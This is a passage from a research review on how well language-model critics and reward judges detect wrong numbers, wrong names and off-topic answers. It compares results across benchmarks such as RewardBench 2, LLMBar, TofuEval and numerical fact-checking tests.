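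Names may have looked easier to check than they are because of two features of the reports. Of the 317 wrong names in the training reports, 290 were teams or days of the week, and only 21 were players. Many of the wrong names were in the last sentence, which announced the next game. The systems had no data about that game, so the names they generated were usually wrong. A checker could find many of these errors just by flagging every name in the last sentence. The same checker might do considerably worse on a text where wrong names were scattered unpredictably.

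The low scores for words also have a mixed explanation. A program could check "double-double" with a rule because the term has an exact definition, but "led" has no such definition, and the raters sometimes disagreed about it. For example, a player with 25 points may have led the scoring while a teammate with 22 points, ten rebounds and ten assists had the better game. Numbers have an advantage partly because people agree on when they are wrong.

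### Statements that are true but misleading

Charles-UPF checked each sentence separately, so it could not detect a context error. The zeros for context errors are therefore only limited evidence that topic errors are hard, although both kinds can consist entirely of true statements. The line about Isaiah Thomas's 15 points misleads only because of the sentence before it, and the reply about all homeless people is a topic error only because of the claim it answers.

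But a context error leads the reader to a specific false belief, here that Thomas played for the Grizzlies. A critic that worked out what the sentence implied could look up his team and refute it. A topic error offers no such fact to look up, because the fault is that the reply does not answer the claim. The basketball reports had no claim to answer, so we can't infer from a zero for context errors what a system would have scored on topic errors.

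The zeros for context errors are probably due largely to how the 2021 systems worked, and don't show that these errors are inherently difficult to detect. With a human rater, Laval's recall on them rose from 0 to 0.750, higher than the 0.679 for wrong words, although precision was only 0.400. The rater must have spotted them without useful highlights, since Laval's automatic system had found none.

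More recent lists keep the idea under another name. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) has a "Misleading" category for facts that are technically true but leave out something important or distort the context. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026) gives a language model the data and asks it to mark incorrect, uncheckable and misleading passages. Irrelevant text goes under "Other", together with repetition. The model may well notice irrelevant sentences, but the results would not show separately how often it did.

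### TofuEval

By 2024, researchers were asking language models to find errors in summaries by other language models. For *TOFUEVAL*, Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues (2024) collected 1,479 summaries of interviews and city council meetings, each meant to cover one topic from the conversation. Professional linguists judged whether the source supported each of the 3,966 sentences and explained the errors in the unsupported ones.

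The team sorted the errors into seven types, none of them specifically for numbers or names. The closest to a wrong attribution is "mis-referencing", where a property from the source is attached to the wrong entity. One summary described "the current fleet" as over budget, when the source had said this about the planned replacement fleet. A miscalculated figure could count as a "reasoning error". In one example, three carmakers planned to cut 30,000, 30,000 and 40,000 jobs, and the summary gave the total as 300,000.

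All the checkers in the comparison by error type did fairly well on "extrinsic information", material that is not in the source. Even there, GPT-3.5-Turbo found only about half of the errors, around 30% below the rate for small checkers trained specifically to compare texts. The small checkers also had higher recall than the language models on every other type of error. GPT-4 still had higher balanced accuracy than the small checkers in most settings because it raised fewer false alarms.

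Tang and colleagues suggest that extrinsic information is easy to find because it introduces unfamiliar noun phrases or events. If they are right, a new name stands out largely because nothing in the source matches it, while a misattribution uses only elements found in the source. They also found that summaries of topics the conversation had barely touched on contained much more extrinsic information than summaries of its main topics, and that GPT-4 judged their sentences far more accurately, which fits this explanation. For the council meetings, GPT-4's balanced accuracy was 90.3% on these marginal topics and 67.5% on the main ones.

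TofuEval provides little evidence about irrelevant text, even though it focuses on topics. The linguists scored relevance separately, and the checkers only had to decide whether sentences agreed with the source.

### Detection by error type since 2025

Tests from 2025 and 2026 show that newer models still have trouble with particular types of error, but in some of the tests the most troublesome type is neither names nor numbers.

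Zhong and Litman (2025), in *A Tale of Evaluating Factual Consistency*, tested checkers on summaries of long documents. The next table gives recall for one of their collections, UniSumEval. AlignScore is a small trained checker, and FineSurE prompts a large language model. BeSpoke is a fact-checking model with seven billion parameters, and Zhong and Litman adjusted its scores for the structure of the text.

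| Type of error | Faulty sentences | AlignScore | FineSurE | BeSpoke, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information not in the source | 212 | 42.5% | 64.6% | 59.9% |
| Sentence error | 103 | 29.1% | 85.4% | 77.7% |
| Entity error | 50 | 46.0% | 84.0% | 64.0% |
| Relation error | 27 | 40.7% | 66.7% | 51.9% |

Entity errors were the easiest type for AlignScore to catch, but not for the other two checkers. On an older collection, DiverSumm, AlignScore caught 97.9% of the sentences with information from outside the source but only 74.4% of those with entity errors. Which type is easiest evidently depends on the checker and the texts. All three checkers also flagged far too many sentences. On UniSumEval, over 75% of the sentences they marked as wrong were correct.

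Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found a much more regular pattern in *Halluverse-M^3*, a test in English, Arabic, Hindi and Turkish. They gave 14 models a correct text and a version with one planted error. Every model, in every language, did best on entity errors, worse on relation errors and worst on sentence-level errors, which add an unsupported statement. For English question answering, GPT-4.1 scored 95.0% on entity errors, 85.1% on relation errors and 72.8% on sentence-level errors.

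However, the models were told that each text contained an error, were given the original for comparison, and only had to name the type of error. This probably explains an apparent conflict with TofuEval, where added information was the easiest type to catch. A model may detect that a statement is new and still label it a relation error. The test also provides little evidence about numbers, because its formal definition counts a changed date or quantity as a relation error.

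Language models also compare texts less literally than the 2017 metric did. Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, asked four large models to describe every inconsistency between a summary and its source. The best F1 was 0.67. The models most often missed details that were true but absent from the source, such as the correct city for a protest. When the researchers replaced such details with similar but false ones, 88.1% of the replacements were detected. The models seem to have relied on their own knowledge when the source lacked the evidence. This supports the case that names are easier to check, at least for well-known facts, since a true name that the source omits is not a wrong name.

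Wrong numbers can also be hard to detect. *FRED* (2025) tested small models trained to detect errors on questions about financial reports. Two versions of Phi-4-mini did poorly on wrong numbers. The larger Phi-4 models had high precision on wrong numbers but lower recall, so they may have missed a notable share of them. Financial questions often require arithmetic on several figures, so this is the same weakness seen with calculated scores in basketball reports.

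The best evidence about more recent models comes from *LongNovel* (2026), a test in Chinese and English. It has 600 summaries of passages from novels, with passages of about 16,000 to 100,000 tokens. Half of the summaries contain errors, some natural and some planted. A model gets credit for an error type only if its explanation identifies the same mistake as the answer key, which is stricter than only requiring it to flag the right summary.

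GPT-5.2 found 82.81% of the number errors but only 36.25% of the errors in the order of events. Those percentages would fit 53 out of 64 and 29 out of 80, and if those are the counts, the gap is much too large to be due to chance. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did best on event errors, which are mistakes about what happened, and found 78.71% of them. Across the models, number and event errors were the easiest to find, and errors of chronology and cause were the hardest. Entity errors fell in between, perhaps because the category includes wrong pronouns and reversed roles as well as wrong names. A critic may have to follow a whole scene in a novel to work out who did what to whom.

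*LongNovel* also tried a form of the matching procedure on long texts. The researchers cut each summary into pieces of about 75 characters, found the matching part of the novel for each piece, and rejected the whole summary if any piece failed. On passages of 64,000 tokens, this raised GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy from 81% to 83% but lowered DeepSeek-v3's from 68% to 51%, about the level of guessing. Dividing a text into simple facts makes each check easier, but a long text needs many checks, and the drop probably came from small mistakes adding up across them. A checker that wrongly rejects 3% of correct pieces will reject about 46% of correct summaries that have 20 pieces.

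GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet both date from late 2025, and newer models may have narrowed the gaps. But for the models in *LongNovel*, numerical errors were still among the easiest to detect. The paper compared them with mistakes about chronology, cause and character, and not with topic errors, because none of its eight error types covers a summary that is accurate but about the wrong thing.

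## The case that off-topic text is easier to spot

If a reply says 7,836 people were on the streets instead of 7,636, every other word is still right, and a critic that doesn't check that figure will miss the error. An answer to the wrong question differs from a good answer in nearly every sentence, so a critic could miss most of the differences and still catch the error. It can also spot the mismatch using only the question and the answer, whereas it has to know or look up the true count to reject 7,836.

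If this argument is right, topic errors should be the easiest of the three kinds to detect. The best evidence comes from *RewardBench 2*, where the strongest judges all did better at rejecting off-topic answers than inaccurate ones. Older programs that score text by its similarity to a reference illustrate the first half of the argument, because a changed number hardly affects their scores.

### Why similarity scores miss a changed number

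A similarity metric scores a text by how closely it resembles a reference, usually one a person wrote for the same purpose. The simplest metrics count shared words. Suppose the reference is "Only 7,636 people in Australia were sleeping rough."

| Reply | Words also in the reference | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number: "Only 122,494 people in Australia were sleeping rough." | 7 of 8 | 88% |
| Off topic: "In Australia, 122,494 people were experiencing homelessness." | 4 of 7 | 57% |
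| Correct: "Just 7,636 slept outdoors across Australia." | 2 of 6 | 33% |

The off-topic reply scores well below the one with the wrong number, as expected, but the correct reply scores lowest. Word overlap penalizes any departure from the reference, whether in subject or only in wording.

BERTScore, published in 2020, was meant to fix this. It uses a language model to turn each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token's meaning in context. It then matches each token in the text with the most similar token in the reference and averages the similarities:

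precision = (1/n) × Σ (highest similarity between token i and any token in the reference)

Recall is the same calculation starting from the reference, and the usual score combines precision and recall. Synonyms now count as near matches, but so do different numbers, because numbers occur in similar contexts. If seven of the eight words match perfectly and the two different numbers have a similarity of 0.9 (an invented value), the precision is still 0.988, because averaging gives the one word that makes the sentence false the same weight as "in".

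Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*, compared such scores with human opinion. They made small changes to good texts, such as turning "Cameron is the director of Titanic" into "Kate is the director of Titanic", or a birth year of 1990 into 1950. Fifteen computer science graduates rated how much each type of change altered the meaning, and the team subtracted the metric's drop from the human one:

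deviation = (human score after − before) − (metric score after − before)

For translations with changed names or numbers, scores from BERTScore and two similar metrics, BLEURT and MoverScore, fell far less than human scores did. The deviation is the drop in the metric's score minus the drop in the human score, so drops of 0.1 and 0.8 give a deviation of −0.7.

*On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that altered a good translation one token at a time, always choosing the change that kept BERTScore highest. In one case, changing "seven" coworkers to "eight" raised the score by 0.28%. But the program was designed to find failures, and when the team tried to turn these changes into general rules, BERTScore missed the resulting errors in only some of the translations.

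Chen and Eger (2022), in *MENLI*, measured how often metrics fail when a wrong number competes with a correct rewording. One of their references reads "Bilateral trade has increased to more than $100 billion a year." The metric has to score two versions:

- Correct: "Bilateral trade has increased to more than one hundred billion dollars a year."
- Wrong: "Bilateral trade has increased to more than $814 billion a year."

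Random guessing would rank the correct version above the altered one half the time. When the alteration was to a number, name or pronoun, most standard metrics scored between about 29% and 70%, so some did worse than guessing. Metrics built on natural language inference mostly exceeded 90%. Inference models estimate whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and a sentence with the figure $814 billion contradicts one with $100 billion, however similar the sentences are otherwise.

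How badly similarity metrics do depends on what is being compared. As Chen and Eger point out, Karpinska and colleagues (2022) found that recent metrics mostly passed more than 95% of their tests. Those tests compared a translation with a damaged copy of itself, so there was no rewording to penalize. BERTScore usually falls when a number changes, but it falls less than it does for harmless differences in wording, and anyone who sees only the score can't tell which has happened.

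None of this shows that similarity metrics detect topic errors well. Sai and colleagues found that most metrics for text generated from data missed random text added to the output. They also found that no dialogue metric responded properly when a relevant reply was replaced with "I'm sorry, can you repeat?"

He and colleagues got a more favourable but mixed result. They tested UniEval, which uses a trained model to answer yes-or-no questions about a summary, on summaries that belonged to other articles. The average score for consistency with the source fell from 0.859 to 0.044, but the score for relevance fell only from 0.781 to 0.704. The swapped summaries were easy to catch from the consistency score, because the source did not support what they said, but not from the relevance score. A summary consisting only of the claim that it was coherent, consistent and relevant scored 0.900 for relevance,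 higher than the real summaries.

### The Focus and Factuality sets

Current judges are a better test of the argument because they read the question as well as the answer. *RewardBench 2* has a set of questions for each kind of failure. In both sets, the judge picks the best of four answers, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time.

The Focus set has 495 prompts, most of them real requests to chatbots. Malik and colleagues had a language model alter each prompt slightly, then used answers to the altered versions as bad answers to the original. One person had asked about the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945. The three bad answers discuss the bombings' influence on post-war international relations, their long-term environmental effects, and the change in American public opinion. All three are topic errors, because they could be entirely accurate and still not answer the question.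 They are also closer to the original subject than a random answer would be.

The bad answers in the Factuality set, which has 475 prompts, respond to the right question but contain mistakes. A little over half came from models told to include subtle errors, and the rest contain errors that models made without being told to. In response to a question about how Test and one-day cricket differ, one bad answer includes a made-up "bat-smacking bonus" for sixes, and another states that each team plays at least four innings in a Test match. The mistakes are often deep in a long answer. The set also includes errors other than wrong numbers and names, and Malik and colleagues do not give separate results for number and name errors.

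The first seven rows of the table are their results, and the last three are from *Beyond Rubrics*, which appeared in June 2026.

| Judge | Factuality | Focus |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.6% | 98.4% |
| LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b | 87.2% | 96.8% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 68.8% | 97.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 82.7% | 86.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.5% | 80.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.4% | 84.1% |
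| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.3% | 92.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.2% | 74.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 69.1% | 88.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash with written guidance | 84.4% | 92.3% |

Malik and colleagues list 21 leading judges, and all of them did better on Focus. The gap ranges from 3.5 points for Claude Opus 4 to 28.8 for URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B. With fewer than 500 prompts in each set, chance could produce a gap of about five points, so the results for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro do not show that one kind of error is easier to spot than the other. Most of the other gaps are too large for chance to explain. Every judge in *Beyond Rubrics* also did better on Focus, including small models that picked the accurate answer only about half the time.

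### LLMBar, where off-topic answers were hard to reject

The method behind Focus comes from an earlier test, LLMBar, on which judges did much worse. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) collected 419 pairs of answers in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*. One answer in each pair follows the instruction and the other does not, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. A "Natural" set of 100 pairs came from existing collections, and the other 319 were designed to mislead.

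The largest misleading group, called Neighbor, has 134 pairs. For each instruction I, the team searched the same collection for the most similar instruction that was still different enough to need another answer:

I′ = the instruction with the highest similarity to I, among those with similarity below a limit ε

A weak model, LLaMA-7B, answered I, and a stronger model or a person answered I′, so the off-topic answer tended to be better written. The team then had four ChatGPT-based judges compare each pair in both orders, and discarded the pair if most of the eight verdicts were right. They checked the remaining pairs by hand. In a second group, GPTInst, GPT-4 wrote the altered instruction and ChatGPT answered it.

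The next table shows GPT-4's accuracy with three prompts. The first asks which answer is better. The second adds general rules, such as giving priority to whether an answer honestly carries out the instruction. The third also has GPT-4 write criteria for the particular instruction and its own answer before it chooses.

| Pairs | Plain prompt | With rules | With rules, criteria and own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
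| Natural | 93.5% | 95.5% | 96.0% |
| Neighbor | 64.2% | 78.7% | 85.4% |
| GPTInst | 76.6% | 86.4% | 89.7% |

With the plain prompt, GPT-4 chose the polished answer to the wrong instruction in more than a third of the Neighbor pairs. Two early reward models got only 17.9% and 38.1% of the pairs right. They evidently gave more weight to polish than to relevance, since a judge that ignored both would have scored about 50%. People had little trouble, and two experts agreed on 57 of 60 misleading pairs.

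With the rules in place, asking GPT-4 to reason before answering reduced its accuracy on Neighbor from 78.7% to 75.0%. Zeng and colleagues observed that the written reasoning often favoured the superficially better answer even more strongly.

More recent results suggest that small judges still have this weakness. *VERA* (October 2026) describes a way to keep updating a trained judge and reports average accuracy over LLMBar's four misleading groups. A judge with 8 billion parameters went from 59.63% to 64.95%, and one with 14 billion from 57.05% to 70.18%. Two of the four groups contain answers that are unhelpful or wrong in other ways, so these averages don't measure topic errors alone. Still, they are well below the 98.4% that an 8-billion-parameter reward model achieved on Focus.

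Differences in how the tests were made probably explain much of this. Focus uses the altered prompts from LLMBar but not the filter that discarded easy cases. Malik and colleagues also don't say that they had stronger writers produce the off-topic answers. Without those two features, the good answer is usually at least as well written as the bad ones, so favoring polish doesn't lower a judge's score. The high Focus scores therefore show that judges can recognize an off-topic answer when it has no other advantage. LLMBar is a better test of whether they can do so when the off-topic answer is the more impressive one.

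### Choosing among four answers and judging one

Ranking four answers is easier than a critic's usual job of judging one, partly because it requires no standard for what counts as off topic. Suppose a reward model gives the good answer to one question a score of 3.4 and the three off-topic answers 3.1, 2.9 and 2.8. For a second question, it gives the good answer 5.6 and the off-topic ones 5.0, 4.7 and 4.5. The model ranks the good answer first both times. But if it judged single answers by a fixed cut-off, it would either accept all three off-topic answers to the second question or reject the good answer to the first, which scores lower than any of them.

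This objection applies to both sets, so it can't explain the gap between them unless comparison helps more with topic than with facts. It might, because good answers often repeat the wording of the question. The good answer about the atomic bomb mentions "reasons for and against", while the openings of the three bad ones do not. A judge that looks at all four together could pick the one whose wording is closest to the question. However, comparison can expose factual errors too. If one answer gives a Test side two innings and another gives it four, at least one of them is wrong.

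Malik and colleagues had language models choose among four answers and also rate each answer separately. Comparing the two methods might have settled this, but the team published only the better result for each model. Even the separate ratings would not be a full test, because the team used them only to rank the four answers.

MisMitiFact's topic critic judged each reply alone, which is harder. That could explain some of its low ratings, but the number and entity critics worked under the same conditions and did better.

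### Were the two sets equally hard?

The errors in the Factuality set were planted under instructions to make them subtle, whereas an off-topic answer in the Focus set is wrong from its first sentence. Nobody adjusted the sets to make the average topic error as hard to notice as the average factual one, and it isn't clear how anyone could. If Malik and colleagues had planted obvious factual errors, such as a human being who weighed 635 grams, and compared them with answers that drifted off topic only in the last paragraph, the topic errors might well have been harder to spot.

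Their own training experiments give a more direct reason to doubt that off-topic text is easier to spot. They trained reward models from the same starting model, Tulu 3 8B, on two collections of human or machine preferences between answers. With the Skywork collection, the judge scored 62.9% on Factuality and 93.7% on Focus. With the Tulu collection, it scored 74.3% on Factuality and 71.3% on Focus. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on the Tulu collection had an even larger gap in favor of Factuality, scoring 79.6% against 63.2% on Focus. The test was the same each time, so which kind of error is easier to spot evidently depends on what the judge has learned to reward. Most of the leading judges may have been trained on data that happened to be good for learning relevance.

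The labels are another problem. An answer in the Focus set is off topic because it responds to a different prompt, and the team checked this method rather than every example. In the Factuality set, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 decided which answers were accurate. If both made the same mistake, the label is wrong and a correct judgment is marked as an error. If this happened in one case in ten, a perfect judge would score only 90%, not far above the best result in the table. The real rate is unknown. Discarding the cases where the two models disagreed probably raised scores by removing many of the hardest questions.

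The team kept only the cases in which Claude Sonnet 3.7, when asked which of the four answers was most accurate, chose the labelled one. Yet when it took the test as a judge, it scored only 73.3%. The judging instructions were different because they told it to pick the best answer or rate each one, and a fluent, detailed answer with one mistake can look better than a plain answer with none. Some of its failures on Factuality may therefore reflect how it weighed accuracy against other qualities, rather than an inability to see the errors. An answer to the wrong question has no such advantage over a correct one.

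The DeepSeek results support the same conclusion. *Beyond Rubrics* used 100 examples from each set to write a page of guidance on how to judge that kind of question, then tested it on the remaining examples. The guidance raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score by 15.3 points on Factuality but only 3.7 on Focus, so the gap between the two shrank from 19.5 points to 8.0. Focus had less room to improve, but the model had not changed, so it must already have been able to identify many of the inaccurate answers.

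There is still a gap of 8.0 points, which is unsurprising because judges in *RewardBench 2* get no evidence. They can reject an answer about the wrong aspect of the atomic bombings using only the prompt, but they have to know the rules of cricket to reject an incorrect answer about the sport. MisMitiFact's critics, by contrast, could check a number against the evidence.

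## Does the critic have a source to check against?

MisMitiFact's critics had evidence to check against, but the judges in *RewardBench 2*'s Factuality set did not. If this difference explains the conflicting results, wrong numbers should be much harder to catch without a source. Iwamoto and colleagues allowed no outside source in their tests at Nikkei, so their results show how well a critic can detect errors from memory and context alone.

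### Newspaper errors without a source

The Nikkei team began with 234 corrections that the newspaper printed between 2020 and 2023. They sorted them into 121 wrong words (including 57 names), 79 wrong numbers, 30 faulty phrases and four grammatical slips. They chose seven types of error that were common and easy to imitate, and planted 1,100 such errors in articles from December 2020. They left another 100 articles unaltered. When they changed a word, they changed it throughout the article so that no other mention would reveal the error.

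On these planted errors, GPT-5.4 had an F1 (the combined measure of precision and recall) of 52.0%. In a parallel test on Japanese Wikinews articles, its overall F1 was 45.0%. The team also published the model's scores for each type of error in that test.

| Type of error | Example from Nikkei's corrections | Corrections | F1 on Wikinews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Washington State for Oregon State | 57 | 43.7% |
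| Wrong character with the same sound | Two spellings of the surname Honda | 23 | 40.8% |
| Opposite | Employment for unemployment | 14 | 41.2% |
| Value, same number of digits | ¥30 million for ¥35 million | 29 | 37.3% |
| Date | June 2020 for June 2021 | 24 | 34.0% |
| Magnitude | Two tons for 20,000 tons | 15 | 70.2% |
| Unit or period | Per barrel for per gallon | 11 | 57.1% |

Wrong numbers include both the easiest and the hardest errors in the table to detect. A model needs only a rough idea of scale to catch a claim that a person weighed 635 grams, or a planted error in which SoftBank bought the chip designer Arm for 300 million yen, when the real price was about 3 trillion yen. Another article gave the number of North American plants on strike as 29 instead of 31. Both figures are plausible, so a model can't catch the error unless it remembers the exact count.

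The team also graded the planted errors in the Nikkei articles by what someone would need in order to detect them.

- **Context alone.** A company "decreased" from 306 stores to 693.
- **Context and world knowledge.** An article about Donald Trump's private banker at Deutsche Bank names Barack Obama instead.
- **Difficult even with world knowledge.** A percentage in a report on vaccines is 31% instead of 24%.

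GPT-5.4 did best on errors it could detect from context and much worse on errors that required world knowledge, which made up most of the test. For the first group, the article itself serves as the source. It gives both store counts, so the model only has to compare them with the verb.

Language models seem to make few of the number errors that are easiest to catch. Iwamoto and colleagues sorted 620 false answers from two collections of model-written text by the same scheme, and only one was an error of magnitude, unit or same-sounding character. Most of the wrong numbers had as many digits as the right ones. Models had produced 375 of the 620 answers under instructions to be wrong, so this is only partly evidence about natural errors. Without magnitude and unit errors, GPT-5.4's F1 averages about 36% on numbers and 44% on names. With about 100 cases for each type of number error, this gap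 could be due to chance, but the results don't show the clear lead for numbers that Xu and colleagues found.

### Similar changes with the source supplied

The best comparison comes from work on real claims that contain numbers. *QuanTemp* (V, Anand and colleagues, 2024) collected 15,514 such claims from fact-checking organizations, along with evidence from the web. *NumPert* (Aarnes and Setty, 2025) changed the numbers in QuanTemp's true claims in several ways and asked models for a verdict, always with the evidence supplied. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (Aarnes and Setty, 2026) repeated the test with newer models.

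The next table shows how often each model gave the right verdict. The figures for GPT-5.4 Pro are from the 2026 paper, which used a slightly different selection of claims.

| Version of a true claim | Right verdict | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 | GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | True | 82.7% | 76.2% | 78.1% |
| Random value of the same length | False | 96.7% | 89.2% | 90.1% |
| Wrong value written in words | False | 83.6% | 86.4% | 86.1% |
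| Range that excludes the value | False | 93.1% | 92.0% | 93.4% |
| Sign reversed, such as −4% for 4% | False | 54.9% | 33.3% | 39.2% |
| Rounded, with "about" | True | 60.7% | 75.3% | 77.0% |
| Range that includes the value | True | 43.9% | 73.4% | 82.4% |

With a source to check against, GPT-5.4 Pro rejected 90.1% of the claims in which a random value of the same length replaced the correct one. The Nikkei team made its wrong values in nearly the same way, and GPT-5.4 had an F1 of 37.3% on them without a source. This difference is the strongest sign in either study that a source makes wrong numbers easier to catch.

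The comparison is still loose because GPT-5.4 had to find the wrong word somewhere in a Japanese news article, whereas GPT-5.4 Pro only had to judge one English claim. GPT-5.4 Pro also rejected 22% of the unaltered true claims, so part of its success with altered ones may come from a general tendency to answer "false". Its balanced accuracy on random values is 84%, the average of its accuracy on true claims (78.1%) and on claims altered with random values (90.1%).

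The low scores for reversed signs suggest that models judge claims partly by whether the digits match the evidence. Changing 4% to −4% leaves the digits the same, and GPT-5.4 Pro accepted most claims altered this way. But there were only about 50 such claims, and a minus sign is easy to mistake for a dash.

### Numbers that are hard to check even with the evidence

**Rounding.** It is fair to report 1,025 dollars as "about 1,000 dollars" but not as "about 1,200 dollars", and there is no fixed rule for how much rounding is acceptable. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 82.7% of the true claims as written, but only 60.7% when their numbers were correctly rounded. A critic with this weakness would wrongly flag good replies.

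Too much tolerance causes the opposite mistake, and how much is acceptable depends on the words around the number. One model that Aarnes and Setty trained for their 2026 paper classified the claim that a film had grossed "more than $25 million" as supported by the figure "$24.9 million". The two figures differ by only 0.4%, but "more than" makes the claim false.

**The group a number describes.** One claim in *QuanTemp* is that American families making $86,000 would pay $794 more in taxes on average under a Republican tax plan. The evidence contains both figures, so a program that extracts numbers and looks for matches would probably pass the claim. But the $794 is an average for the 8 million households in that income range whose taxes would rise. They were only 6.5% of the nearly 122 million households in the bottom three fifths by income. The claim is false because it applies the average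 for those households to everyone.

Some claims take arithmetic to check. One is that discretionary spending rose by "over 20-some percent in two years" without the stimulus and by over 80 percent with it. A critic has to find spending at the start and end of the period, work out how much of it was stimulus, and calculate two percentages. Comparisons between quantities were among the hardest claims for the pre-2024 systems that V and colleagues tested.

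A critic can reject a correct claim because its source is out of date. Australia had 89,700 homeless people in 2006 and about 122,000 in 2021, so a critic with only the older figure would reject a correct reply about 2021. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) gathered 1,913 claims that language models had made in response to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. The answers to 46% of the questions can change over time, for instance when a government revises a tax exemption. When models were told which date to judge by, the accuracy of some models' verdicts rose or fell, while that of others hardly changed.

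In some sources, the same value occurs many times with different meanings. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) studied research papers that AI agents had written about their own experiments. They had all the files the agents had produced, and people labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions. About four in five of the unsupported numbers did occur in the agent's files, but they belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. One paper reported a result of 0.1000. That value appeared 24 times in the files, and the closest match was a configuration setting.

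A check that tests only whether a value is present in the files accepted 87–95% of these misattributed numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a stricter check that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around it in the files. It then repeats the search for up to ten slightly different values and certifies the number only if the original value matches better than all of them.

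The stricter program certified only 85 numbers, or 23% of the total. Of these, 78 were properly supported, but so were most of the numbers it rejected. A language model given the same evidence accepted more of the properly supported numbers, but also about three times as many misattributed ones.

### When the critic has to find the source

These tests supplied the evidence, but in practice a critic often has to search for it, and the search may return the wrong passage. V and colleagues measured how much this lowers performance using macro-F1, the average of separate F1 scores for "true", "false" and "conflicting" claims. A small model that they trained on the claims scored 52.5% when they used each claim as a search query, and 57.1% when they first broke the claim into questions and searched for those. It scored 62.9% with the fact-checkers' own explanations as evidence. That last score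 is probably a little high, because an explanation of why a claim is false is easier to use than raw statistics.

The task has since become CheckThat!, a regular competition. *ClaimIQ at CheckThat! 2025* (2025) describes that year's version, in which teams received the top 100 search results for each claim and had to deal with conflicting numbers and dates. For the next edition, according to *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026), the organizers also supplied several lines of reasoning for each claim, and systems had to rank them by how well they led to the correct verdict. This rewards sound reasoning as well as a correct answer.

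Poor evidence can be worse than none. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) gave the same models the same prompt with and without search results. The results helped on AVeriTeC, a collection of claims from fact-checking sites, but lowered accuracy on ClimateCheck, a set of climate claims. Replacing the search results with the correct evidence raised accuracy by 14 to 22 percentage points. The claims in this test were not limited to numbers. Niwa and colleagues also found that models did worse when they had to find the relevant content in longer or multiple sources.

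### Natural errors with and without a passage

Most of the figures so far come from planted errors or from claims that people made. In *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024) built a test called ReaLMistake from errors that GPT-4 and Llama 2 made without being told to. ReaLMistake separates responses that are unfaithful to a text the model was given from responses that get a fact about the world wrong, while many tests mix the two.

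In one task, the models had to say whether a passage supported each part of a claim. In another, they had to answer a question from memory or notice that it contained a false assumption. In a third, they had to write maths problems. Twelve language models then acted as critics, deciding whether each response contained an error. The table shows recall for two of these critics and for human experts.

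| Who wrote the responses | Critic | Passage supplied | From memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-4, January 2024 version | 11.9% | 12.6% |
| GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | 38.6% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4 | Human experts | 95.5% | 86.4% |
| Llama 2 | GPT-4, January 2024 version | 54.8% | 62.1% |
| Llama 2 | Claude 3 Opus | 32.6% | 13.3% |
| Llama 2 | Human experts | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Claude 3 Opus found more errors when it had a passage, but GPT-4 found slightly fewer. These models are nearly three years old, so their recall is weak evidence of what current ones can do. The columns are also not fully comparable, because the tasks differ in more than the passage. A critic in the first task has to check another model's reasoning about whether a claim is supported, which is harder than comparing two numbers. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a source helps equally with every kind of error;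 it helps most when the mistake is a detail that the critic can look up.

### Why success on planted errors may not carry over

GPT-5.4's F1 is much lower on Nikkei's real corrections (16.9%) than on the planted errors (52.0%), and the mix of error types explains very little of the gap. Magnitude and unit errors, which are the easy ones, make up half of the wrong numbers in the planted set but only a third of those in the corrections. However, weighting the Wikinews scores for the seven types by how often each type occurs among the real corrections lowers the average only from about 45% to 44%. The real errors must therefore be harder within each type. Iwamoto and colleagues suggest that they involve more background knowledge and more complicated patterns than swapping a single word can reproduce.

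In the AI-written papers, the agents' errors were mostly real values in the wrong place. A random replacement usually introduces a number that appears nowhere in the source, so a simple search exposes it. Xu and colleagues instead planted numbers from elsewhere in the same evidence, which made their training examples more like the agents' errors, and so more realistic, than random values would have been.

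A critic trained on planted errors can also learn a rule that works only for them. Aarnes and Setty trained a model with 8 billion parameters on altered claims, and it then rejected about 98% of the claims with wrong numbers in their main test. They also tested it on VitaminC, a collection in which people had revised Wikipedia sentences so that the number in the evidence changed but the claim stayed the same. There the model got 78.4% right, down from 91.0% before training. It accepted $24.9 million as more than $25 million, apparently because it had learned to check whether two numbers were roughly equal, which was enough for the altered claims but not for VitaminC. Training on both collections fixed this, giving about 98% accuracy on each.

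Making the planted errors more realistic may not be enough. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports that training on planted multiplication errors did not teach models to correct themselves, even though those errors covered nearly all the mistakes a model made on its own. Correcting one's own work is a different task from criticizing someone else's, so this result may not apply to separate critics.

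*HalluPeer* (2026) has the best evidence on the other side. It tested a detector trained only on planted errors in peer reviews on 1,161 real reviews, and the detector found all 20 of the errors that people had identified. With so few errors, its true recall could be as low as 83%. It also had a false-positive rate of 22.1%, or roughly 250 false alarms if that rate is per review. In that case, only about 7% of the errors it reported would have been real.

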